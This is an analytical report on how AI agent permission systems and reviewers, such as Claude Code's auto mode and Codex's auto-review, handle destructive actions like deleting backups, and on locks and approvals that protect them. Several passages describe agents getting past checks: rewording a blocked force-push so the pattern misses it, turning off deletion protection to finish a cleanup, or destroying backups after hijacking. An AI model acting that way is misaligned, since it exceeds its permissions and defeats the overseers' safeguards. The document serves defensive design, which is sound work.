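Anthropic's engineering post lists force-pushing over history, mass-deleting cloud storage and sending internal data outside as causes of "irreversible loss". It is still sensible to treat force-pushes and data leaks differently in practice, because dropped commits usually survive for weeks and developers often have good reasons to force-push, while nobody can recall a leaked file.

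The requirement to name the target works less well for backups than for branches, where the classifier can use the name to identify the history at risk. If an owner says "delete Monday's snapshot", they have named the resource, so the rule about stateful resources no longer applies. But Monday's snapshot may be the only one left. The owner may not know that, and the classifier can't determine it from the snapshot's name.

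Anthropic handles a few deletions more strictly than force-pushes. No mode or user-written exception can automatically approve deleting "critical paths", such as the root of the disk or the user's home directory. Users can avoid the approval prompt only by turning it off in the mode that bypasses permissions. A command that deletes a critical path is easy to recognise from its text, unlike one that deletes the last backup.

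#### How the rules have changed

*Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) published some of the original rules on the day auto mode launched in March. One rule, "Git Destructive", covered force-pushing, deleting remote branches and rewriting remote history. Another blocked ordinary pushes to the main branch because they bypass review.

Anthropic has since dropped the second restriction, which was about unreviewed code, so the agent can now push to any branch of the repository it is working in except those whose names mark them as deployment targets. Anthropic has kept the block on force-pushes, which guards against lost history.

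An organisation can add its own rule about backups in a sentence of plain English. But if its list of soft rules omits `"$defaults"`, the list replaces Anthropic's, so an administrator trying to protect backups could accidentally remove the rules on force-pushes and production deployments. A developer's personal exception can also override an organisation's soft rule, so a firm limit requires a hard rule or the separate permission system.

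### What Codex always denies

Codex always denies actions that it rates "critical", but OpenAI's documentation doesn't specify whether deleting a last backup is one of them. Vaughan, in *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals*, describes four levels:

| Level | What the reviewing agent does |
|---|---|
| Low or medium | Can approve the action if the policy allows it |
| High | Approves it only if the user has given enough authorisation and no rule forbids it |
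| Critical | Always denies it |

OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* confirms that the reviewer can approve high-risk actions if the user has sufficiently authorised them. So an owner who clearly asks for the last backup to be deleted can have it done if the deletion is classed as high-risk, but the reviewer will refuse if it is classed as critical.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists four kinds of action that the reviewer should block: sending private data to untrusted places, searching for passwords and other credentials, weakening security broadly or persistently, and taking destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage. The page refers to a longer policy in Codex's public code for the exact wording, but the Codex row in the count is based only on the documentation.

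Deleting a backup may or may not count as a destructive action, depending on whether the reviewer considers only immediate damage or also what might happen before the next backup. Trębacz and colleagues include "deleting data" among the harms that Auto-review should prevent, but it is similarly unclear whether that covers deleting a duplicate.

Codex's reviewer has better information than Claude Code's. It receives relevant tool outputs, so if the agent has listed the folder called "old", the reviewer may see that the files are database backups. It can also run its own read-only checks, which could include looking for other copies, although OpenAI notes that it rarely does. A broad rule can work well if the reviewer uses this ability, but OpenAI's published scores don't show how often it does for backups.

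After a denial, the user can approve one retry of that exact action. The reviewer takes the approval into account when it checks the retry, but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Some Codex rules are therefore as firm as Anthropic's hard rule.

Codex has a separate safeguard for tools from other companies. It always requires approval for calls to tools labelled destructive. That would cover a properly labelled "delete snapshot" tool, but few tools have such a label.

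### How practitioners word their rules

Vaughan's sample policy for Codex is stricter about deleting files than about Git. It forbids every command that starts with `rm`, while `git push` and `git reset` only need a person's approval. The Git rule's stated purpose is to review changes to "remote history", so force-pushing is counted as an example within a wider rule. That purpose doesn't fit `git reset`, which changes the local copy.

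Under this policy, an agent can't delete even one temporary file with `rm`. A command that deletes a cloud snapshot matches neither rule, so Codex's other settings determine how it is handled.

Five other guards for coding agents also restrict force-pushes. They came from searches about force-pushes, so they can't show how common such rules are, and the count excludes them. They do show how differently people word the same rule:

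- Ward denies forced pushes, including those that mirror a whole repository and those that use a plus sign before the branch name instead of the word "force". It also denies deleting or moving `.git`, the hidden folder that holds a project's history.
- *Security and guardrails* has a category called "history rewriting", which includes forced pushes and hard resets to the remote's version.
- *Policy schema* gives the pattern `git push --force*` in a sample list of commands to block.
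- Agence (2026) lists force-pushing to the main branch together with dropping a database.
- Apache Magpie has a guard called "empty-rebase" for one kind of force-push.

Ward's rule about the `.git` folder comes closest to protecting a means of recovery in its own right, since deleting only that folder leaves the current files untouched.

A rule can name an action and still miss it, as the pattern `git push --force*` in *Policy schema* shows. If the software matches commands from their first word, this pattern catches `git push --force origin main` but misses `git push origin main --force`, which does the same thing. It also catches `--force-with-lease`, the safer version of the command. An agent whose safer command was blocked could therefore run the more dangerous one by changing the word order.

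Agence's pairing also treats dropped commits like a dropped database, although the commits usually survive in other clones and the database may not survive anywhere.

### Branch protection and "risk-amplifying" changes

Hsu and colleagues come closest to proposing a tier for actions that make later mistakes worse. Their working draft describes a document called an Agent Reliability Profile, in which a bank claims that an agent works reliably under stated conditions. The bank must specify how independently the agent acts, where it works, which kinds of action it may take and which controls contain it.

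They sort actions into twelve classes, including these:

| Class | Examples | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A5, write internal | Case notes, tickets | Reversible |
| A6, submit or commit internal | Merging code, closing a case | Semi-reversible |
| A7, external communication | Notifying a customer, publishing | Hard to reverse |
| A9, move funds | Releasing a wire transfer | Irreversible |
| A11, access and infrastructure change | Altering permissions, deploying to production, changing branch protection | Irreversible and risk-amplifying |
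| A12, delegate or spawn | Creating sub-agents, granting credentials | Amplifying |

Turning off branch protection, for example, is easy to reverse, since an administrator can usually turn it back on in a moment. The danger is that someone can force-push while it is off. Rating the change near the top of the scale makes sense only if the rating includes what the change makes possible, which is also the main argument for rating backup deletion highly.

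Hsu and colleagues order their classes up to actions that "amplify the agent's own capability surface", or increase what the agent can do. Turning off branch protection does that, but deleting a backup only makes the agent's existing abilities more dangerous. A bank that followed the wording closely could therefore leave backup deletion out of A11.

None of the twelve classes includes deletion as an example. One bank might treat deleting a snapshot as an internal write, which is "reversible", while another treats it as an infrastructure change, which is "irreversible and risk-amplifying". Hsu and colleagues want two institutions to describe the same agent in the same way, so this is a gap by their own standard. Adding deletion of a last backup to A11 would close the gap, but adding every backup deletion would rank deleting a spare snapshot above making a wire transfer.

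Another part of the framework could deal with lost backups more thoroughly. Removing a critical control ordinarily voids a Profile, and the possible controls include rollback of any committed change. If a bank relied on rollback as a critical control and the agent deleted the copies needed for rollback, the bank would arguably have to withdraw its claim for everything the agent does. This would address ratings that become false when a backup disappears, but only if somebody noticed the deletion, because a Profile describes the agent at one point in time.

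### Does deleting a saved copy change other ratings?

Waghmare and Sufi rate each call by its own effects, assuming it succeeds as requested. Deleting a saved copy changes a later call's rating only if that rating explicitly depends on the copy. For the tiers between the lowest and highest, their suggested policy lets an agent take R1 actions if it then notifies someone, requires approval or a pre-approved budget for R2, and requires approval each time for R3.

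The software handles that case by checking for a saved copy and returning the call to its stricter class if an agent has deleted the copy. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, the software withheld the edit every time the saved copy was unavailable.

A rating can also rely on recovery without any such check. For example, a tool's record might rate "delete file" as restorable because the service's trash folder keeps files for 30 days. If an agent cuts that period to one day, the record stays the same, and the next deletion still counts as restorable. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that records can become outdated when a deployment changes, and their experiments didn't cover expiring retention periods.

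Rating a backup deletion by its own effect can also make the rating depend on the state of the database. While the database is healthy, the owner can replace a deleted backup by making a new one. If the owner accepts the new backup as equivalent and its cost is known, the deletion is R2, and a cleanup agent with a pre-approved budget could go ahead. After someone drops a table, the same deletion is R4, because nothing can recreate the lost rows. The rating is therefore lower before the accident, when the owner can still keep the backup that will be needed. An old backup with unique past versions would be R4 from the start, as would any deletion tool without a rating or trusted hints.

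Waghmare and Sufi's software can take earlier actions into account when it looks for leaks. Once a session has read data, the software raises the rating of any call that could send data outside to R4, unless the operator has approved every destination. A similar rule could raise the rating of later deletions and updates once a session has removed a backup or shortened its retention period, but Waghmare and Sufi tested this kind of rule only for leaks.

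This would come too late to save the backup, so it would work best alongside a strict rating for the first deletion. But it would stop the software from treating the next mistake as recoverable when it no longer is.

### Naming what must survive

Another approach is to let the user name the things that must not change. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, an interface for agents that operate ordinary applications through the screen. For example, a user who postpones a briefing by a day needs the calendar entry and the announcement to change, but wants a flight booking to stay the same.

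TaskVM keeps three records: the desired state, the facts to preserve and the state it can currently observe. A separate verifier looks at fresh screens and accepts the task only if both of these conditions hold:

observed state satisfies desired state, and observed state satisfies preserved facts

An owner could ask an agent to free 50 GB and list "last night's backup still exists" as a fact to preserve. A verifier would then check whether the backup exists, without needing to recognise a dangerous command, so it could catch an unusual way of deleting it. But the check happens after the action, when the backup may already be gone. The owner also has to know about the backup, and the verifier has to be able to see it on a screen.

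TaskVM also marks each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. Before a rollback, it shows which steps it can restore and which effects it can't automatically compensate for. The count excludes TaskVM because its labels describe what a rollback can do, not which actions need permission.

Participants in a 37-person study felt more able to recover from errors with TaskVM than with a chat interface, and trusted the agent more. Yang and colleagues replayed the same agent actions in both interfaces, so the study measures impressions and can't show whether people would lose less data with TaskVM.

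### Why backups might be missing

The schemes don't explain why they leave out backups, so the following reasons are conjecture.

The simplest explanation for the focus on Git is that many of these rules are for coding tools, and programmers use Git every day. This fits Vaughan's policy and the five guards, but it doesn't fully explain Claude Code's list. Anthropic's rules also cover cloud storage, Kubernetes clusters, DNS records and production feature flags, so they could easily have included snapshots.

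Companies may also write rules in response to accidents they have noticed. Anthropic mentions three from its internal log: deleting remote Git branches, uploading a login token and attempting to change a production database. Its current rules cover all three. A missing backup is less likely to be logged than a missing remote branch, which a colleague soon notices.

Force-pushing is also easier to catch with a list of text patterns, because the command can be written in only a few ways, while deleting a backup takes a different command on nearly every service. This explanation is weaker for Claude Code and Codex, whose reviewers read rules in plain language. If those reviewers knew which backup was the last, they could apply "don't delete the last backup" to any service.

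A broad rule may have seemed enough. Anthropic's rule about stateful resources applies when no more specific deletion rule does, so it is clearly meant to cover actions that the list doesn't name. Each rule added to the list can also block legitimate work, and deleting old snapshots is usually legitimate.

Research taxonomies generally describe one action at a time, so an entry for "delete snapshot" cannot show that dropping a table becomes permanent once the snapshot is gone.

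## Should these actions need approval, be delayed, or be put out of the agent's reach?

Most backup deletions are routine, so requiring a person's approval for all of them would mainly interrupt ordinary work. It makes more sense to require approval only when an agent is about to delete the last good copy. An owner can also give the agent no way to delete important backups, but this doesn't protect everything an agent might destroy.

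### Routine and legally required deletion

A server that saves a snapshot every night and keeps 30 of them has to delete the oldest one each night. Otherwise the storage bill keeps growing or the disk fills up, and a database on a full disk may stop accepting new data. An agent that refused to delete any snapshot could eventually cause an outage.

Privacy law can also require deletion. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, often entitles people to have their personal data erased "without undue delay". The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators that enforce the GDPR, accepts in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) that altering a backup isn't always advisable. An organisation that leaves a backup unaltered should keep track of erasure requests and apply them to any system it restores.

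Few organisations seem to have settled how to erase data from backups. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) based its findings on 32 regulators and the 764 organisations that answered their questions. Half of the responding regulators raised concerns about backups, and many organisations had no specific procedure for erasing data from them. The EDPB hasn't defined what counts as "undue delay" in erasing data from backups, though it may issue guidance.

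Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) takes a similar view. Its *Right to erasure* lets data stay in a backup until the usual schedule overwrites it, as long as the organisation doesn't use it for anything else. Poland's regulator is stricter. It wrote in November 2025 that organisations must delete the data from backups too, and should choose backup systems that allow this, according to ODO 24's *Data deletion from backups*.

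Suppose a customer asks an online shop to erase her account on 1 March, and the shop keeps daily backups for 30 days. An agent can delete her record from the live database that day and add her request to a list. The last backup containing her record, made that morning, expires on 31 March. If the shop has to restore a February backup on 10 March, her record comes back, and the agent can use the list to delete it again.

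Deleting all 30 backups on 1 March would remove her data sooner, but it would leave the shop with no backups for restoring its other customers' data. The shop should keep its list of requests outside the database, because restoring an old backup would otherwise erase the newest ones.

### How many prompts a strict tier adds

Suppose an agent manages 20 servers and deletes one old snapshot from each every day. If every deletion needs approval, someone has to read 20 prompts a day, or 7,300 a year. At 30 seconds each, that takes about 61 hours a year.

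If one deletion in 2,000 is a mistake, only three or four of those prompts a year will be for a mistaken deletion, and the owner has to read prompts for about 17 hours to find each one. After approving hundreds of correct requests, people reasonably expect the next one to be correct, and they start approving without reading. An owner who reads only one prompt in ten would catch about one mistake every three years. Anthropic has a similar worry about Claude Code's users, who accept 93% of its prompts.

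The agent could combine each day's deletions into one approval prompt, which would cut the total to 365 a year. But the reviewer could then more easily miss a mistake in a list of 20 deletions.

Approval is also harder to get at night, when backup jobs often run. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) proposes an agent design in which an unanswered request counts as a refusal after five minutes by default. If no one answered at 3 a.m., that rule would block all 20 deletions, and the disks would keep filling.

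Fokou's design also limits how often the software can ask for approval, so that an attacker can't wear a person down with harmless requests. Another option is software that learns which actions a user always approves, but Fokou warns that an attacker could train it to become too permissive. Snapshot rotation could have the same effect without an attacker, because after thousands of approvals the software would learn that the user always agrees to delete snapshots.

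### The last-copy rule

A narrower rule would let the agent delete a backup without asking if another copy meets four conditions:

1. It is newer than the backup the agent wants to delete.
2. A person or a scheduled program has recently restored it successfully.
3. It is an independent copy, out of reach of the agent's credentials.
4. It won't expire before the next backup is ready.

If no copy meets all four, the software stops the deletion and asks.

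The restore test matters because a backup can be empty or incomplete without anyone noticing. Google's engineers argue that a team knows it can recover its data only if it does so, and recommend running automated restore tests continuously. Restoring all 20 servers every night might cost too much, but a weekly test is enough for this rule, because a copy tested last Sunday is still newer than the 30-day-old snapshot due for deletion.

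Google's engineers also recommend keeping copies on different kinds of storage, because a flaw in one system can damage every copy that depends on it.

Suppose 0.5% of the deletions have no qualifying copy, perhaps because the latest restore test failed. The agent would ask for approval about 37 times a year instead of 7,300. The owner would also have a good reason to read each prompt, since it would usually mean that a backup is broken.

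The agent could often solve the problem itself by making a new backup, testing it and then deleting the old one. This doesn't work if the disk has no room for a new backup. It is also unsafe if someone has damaged the live data, because the new backup would copy the damage.

The rule would let the agent delete all the older copies at once as soon as there was a single good new one. When Google studied 19 of its own data recoveries, the hardest cases involved gradual corruption or deletion that engineers discovered weeks or months after releasing the faulty software. By then, a recent backup would contain the same damage. The rule therefore needs a minimum history, such as one copy from each of the last three months. For 20 servers, that means always keeping 60 older copies.

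The rule should cover changes to settings as well as deletions, so an agent that shortens the retention period must still leave a copy that qualifies. If the agent turns off the backup schedule, no copy can meet the fourth condition, because there will be no next backup.

### Keeping backups out of reach

The last-copy rule already assumes that the owner has a copy the agent can't delete. Some engineers conclude that owners should put all important backups out of the agent's reach instead of ranking deletions. Snowflake's *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026) argues that an agent needs broad authority to do useful work, so backups under the same account and roles aren't enough as a last resort. Snowflake has an interest in this conclusion because it sells backups that no user or agent can delete, but an academic experiment supports the paper's main point.

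#### An experiment with self-hosted agents

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that run on a user's own machine and keep their memory, instructions and settings in ordinary files. It assumes an attacker has already taken control of the agent, for example through instructions hidden in a document, and tests whether the user can recover the files afterwards.

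They stored backups either under the agent's own user account or in protected storage that the agent couldn't write to. They then corrupted the agent's files, either leaving the backups alone or also destroying every backup the agent could reach:

- When the attack left the backups alone, both kinds of storage restored the files.
- When the attack also destroyed backups, only the protected storage did.

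In a separate test, Chen and colleagues ran eight attacks that damaged different kinds of files in different ways, and protected storage restored the exact contents every time. They didn't run these attacks against backups under the agent's own account, so the evidence that protection makes the difference comes from the smaller comparison. That comparison shows how a backup can fail, but not how often agents destroy backups in practice.

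In the comparison, Chen and colleagues made one legitimate change after each backup, and every successful restore also lost that change. The user also has to know which backup predates the attack, because a recent one may contain the corruption and an older one loses more work.

#### Why a read-only file isn't enough

Chen and colleagues also tested ways to stop an agent from changing its main memory file. Marking the file as read-only prevented the agent from overwriting it, but the agent could still delete it or replace it with another file. On Linux, whether a user can delete a file normally depends on the permissions of its folder. Marking a backup as read-only may therefore protect it from editing but not from deletion.

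Three stronger Linux controls blocked all six methods that Chen and colleagues tried, but they also blocked legitimate updates. This is a serious drawback for an agent's memory, which has to change, and a much smaller one for a finished backup, which nobody needs to edit. Strict protection therefore suits backups better than it suits most of the files an agent works with.

### Ways to protect a backup

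#### Write-once storage locks

A write-once lock stops anyone from overwriting or deleting a file for a set period. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes a compliance mode for files in S3, in which no user, not even the account's most powerful one, can delete a locked version of a file or shorten its lock. A locked version can be removed early only by deleting the whole AWS account.

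In S3's governance mode, a user with a special permission can bypass the lock. A program has to include an explicit bypass instruction in its request, but the S3 web console adds that instruction by default. An agent with this permission that uses the console could therefore delete a locked file without an extra step.

S3 also offers a lock that works like a delay. The owner places a hold on a file and sets a period, such as 14 days. The file stays locked until 14 days after someone releases the hold. If an agent releases the hold by mistake, the owner has those 14 days to extend the lock.

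The agent can still add new versions of a locked file. An ordinary delete request also appears to succeed, but it only adds a delete marker, so the agent may report that it has deleted a backup that still exists. That mistake is much less harmful than reporting that a deleted backup still exists.

#### Vault locks

A vault lock protects all the backups in one store. AWS Backup vaults can be locked in governance mode or compliance mode. In governance mode, users with enough permission can remove the lock. In compliance mode, the owner has a grace period of at least 72 hours to change or remove it. After that, nobody, including AWS, can remove the lock while the vault contains backups.

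Locking a backup vault with the `--changeable-for-days` option creates a compliance lock, and leaving the option out creates a governance lock. An agent asked to "lock the backup vault" could easily omit the option and create a lock that it can later remove.

AWS doesn't charge extra for the lock, but the owner must pay to store the backups until they expire. If an agent mistakenly saves a 2 TB folder to the vault every day for a week, the owner may have to store 14 TB that nobody can delete. If a backup's retention period is "Always", a compliance lock makes the cost permanent.

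Creating a compliance lock can therefore be irreversible too. An owner who stops an agent from deleting backups should also stop it from setting long locks. Closing the AWS account gets around even a compliance lock, because AWS deletes the vault's contents after 90 days unless someone reopens the account.

#### Approval by two people

Azure Backup can require two people to agree to dangerous changes. The owner creates a separate resource called a Resource Guard and gives control of it to someone other than the backup administrator. The administrator then needs that person's permission for each protected operation. Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* specifies that the administrator must start with no permissions on the Resource Guard.

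Without this feature, one administrator can stop a backup and delete its data immediately, according to Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup*. An agent with that administrator's credentials can do the same. Microsoft's *Azure Backup data protection best practices* adds that people with broader roles, such as the owner of the Azure subscription, can also delete backups or turn off their protections.

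Two-person approval doesn't necessarily cover every deletion. Microsoft always requires a second approval for disabling soft delete or removing the approval rule. But an organisation can exempt deleting backup data and shortening retention periods, which are two of the actions an agent is most likely to take.

The main drawback is that this approval takes a second person's time. Requiring it for 20 routine deletions a day would lead both people to approve prompts without reading them. It works better for rare changes, but it fails if the agent runs under an account that has both permissions.

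AWS has a feature with a similar name, multi-party approval, but it is mainly meant to help people reach their backups. If an attacker takes over an AWS account, locked backups are safe, but the owner may have to contact AWS Support to regain access. The feature lets a team of approvers share the backups with a clean account instead (AWS, 2025). Since May, each approver has had to enter a six-digit code sent by email (AWS, 2026). An owner who wants to prevent deletions still needs a lock, even with this feature turned on.

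#### Separate accounts

An owner can also copy backups to a different cloud account and give the agent no credentials for it. AWS describes a setup with a workload account, where the agent would work, and a recovery account for restoring data after a disaster. The backups can go in a third account. For stronger separation, AWS recommends managing the approval team in a different AWS organisation.

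Whoever administers the backup account can still delete the copies, so separation works best together with a lock. The owner has to pay for the extra copy and maintain another set of logins. Those logins have to be stored outside the agent's files, since the PocketOS agent found its token in a file unrelated to its task. After his own loss, Alexey Grigorev chose a simpler kind of separation by adding backups that Terraform doesn't manage.

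#### Delayed deletion

Soft delete, which Railway extended to its API after the PocketOS deletion, suits routine work because it needs no approval prompt, but it uses more storage. If each of the 20 servers keeps 30 daily snapshots and deleted snapshots are kept for another 14 days, the owner stores 44 snapshots per server, which takes about 47% more space if they are all the same size.

Google's engineers warn that long delays before deletion are expensive for systems with a lot of short-lived data, and impractical for services that have promised to destroy data quickly.

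People easily overlook a missing backup, so the owner also needs an alert when a backup enters soft delete. Microsoft's *Soft delete for Azure Backup*, written for Azure's Chinese regions, recommends another alert for when someone turns soft delete off, a change that affects every type of backup in the vault.

#### Deletion protection

Deletion protection is a setting on a database or other resource that makes delete requests fail until someone turns the setting off. It costs nothing and prevents a single mistaken command from deleting the resource. It also protects any backups that the service would delete along with a database.

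However, the same account can often turn deletion protection off. An agent trying to finish a cleanup may respond to the error by turning the protection off and trying again. A legal hold in S3 has the same weakness. It protects a file indefinitely, but any user with permission to place holds can also remove them. Deletion protection is therefore more useful if the agent's credentials don't let it change the setting.

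### What locks leave out

A lock protects only the copies someone has applied it to, and people are unlikely to lock copies against a risk they don't know about. The DataTalks.Club and PocketOS backups could in principle have been locked, but their owners didn't know that deleting the original would also delete the backups.

Locks also don't ensure that new backups are made, and they can even cause new backups to fail. AWS lets an owner set a minimum retention period for a locked vault, and new backups with a shorter period fail. If the minimum is seven days and an agent changes the backup plan's retention period to three, the existing copies are safe but every new backup to that vault fails.

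Duties to erase personal data are harder to reconcile with locks. If a customer's data is in a backup with a seven-year compliance lock, nobody can remove it, even if a regulator orders it. Some organisations replace personal data in backups with random characters, which the EDPB lists as a good practice, but a write-once lock prevents that. Such locks also conflict with the Polish regulator's advice to choose systems that allow deletion from backups.

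A short lock reduces the conflict between protecting backups and meeting erasure requests. If the owner locks each backup for 14 days, an agent can't destroy the newest ones, and the owner can still act on an erasure request within about two weeks. But repairing damage discovered after a month would require an older copy, whose lock would have expired. The right period depends on how long people usually take to notice a loss and how quickly the law requires erasure.

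#### Saving a copy before each action

Backup locks don't protect uncommitted work, because no backup contains it yet. To protect this work, Fokou's design splits the agent into a program that reasons and a program that acts, called the engine. The reasoning program can't access the disk and has to send each request to the engine. Before the engine overwrites or deletes a file, or changes a configuration, it saves the earlier contents so that a user can restore them with a command.

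The agent can't delete these saved copies, because the engine blocks any attempt to change them. But by default, the engine keeps at most 100 copies, for up to 30 days. If it drops the oldest copy when it reaches the limit, an agent that makes 100 more edits after a bad deletion would push out the copy the user needs. Fokou also acknowledges that the whole design fails if someone compromises the engine.

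The method also works poorly for clearing a full disk. To delete a 200 GB backup safely, the engine would first have to make a 200 GB copy of it. If that copy is on the same disk, the deletion frees no space until the copy expires.

Scripts may be another gap, because the engine's safety checks examine the command that starts a script but not the script's contents. If a script deletes 500 files, the engine may be unable to identify which files to save before the script runs.

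Fokou tested how well the software blocks harmful actions, but not how well it restores files. With default settings, the software blocked 277 of 280 simulated attacks and none of 50 legitimate actions. One of the three attacks it missed was the deletion of a temporary file, which the reviewing model rated low-risk. That model is designed to receive no information about the task, so it had little basis for judging whether the file mattered.

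#### Services that other companies run

An agent can also delete a customer record in a sales program or a project on a design website. The user's own locks don't apply there, and the company that runs the service may not offer any. A local copy may preserve the text, but it might not restore comments, permissions or links to other records. Fokou's design can't reverse actions on outside services, and Fokou recommends requiring human approval for the irreversible ones. Approval is therefore most useful where the owner can't set a lock or a delay.

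### Asking, delaying and locking compared

| Approach | What it prevents | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a person | A deletion that the person recognises as a mistake, on any service | The person gets too many prompts, is asleep, or can't tell which copies would be left |
| Delaying the deletion | Permanent loss, if someone notices the mistake in time | Nobody notices that a backup is missing, someone turns off the delay beforehand, or the owner needs the space now |
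| Locking the copy | Early deletion by the agent, whatever command it uses | Nobody locked the data, new backups have stopped, or the law requires erasure before the lock ends |

An owner can combine these measures so that routine work needs very few approvals. On the 20 servers, the backup service could delete old snapshots on a fixed schedule, with a 14-day lock on each new one. The agent would have permission to create backups but not to delete them, so the owner would no longer get the 7,300 approval requests. The agent would need approval only to change the schedule, a retention period or a lock. If that happened once a month, the owner would get 12 requests a year.
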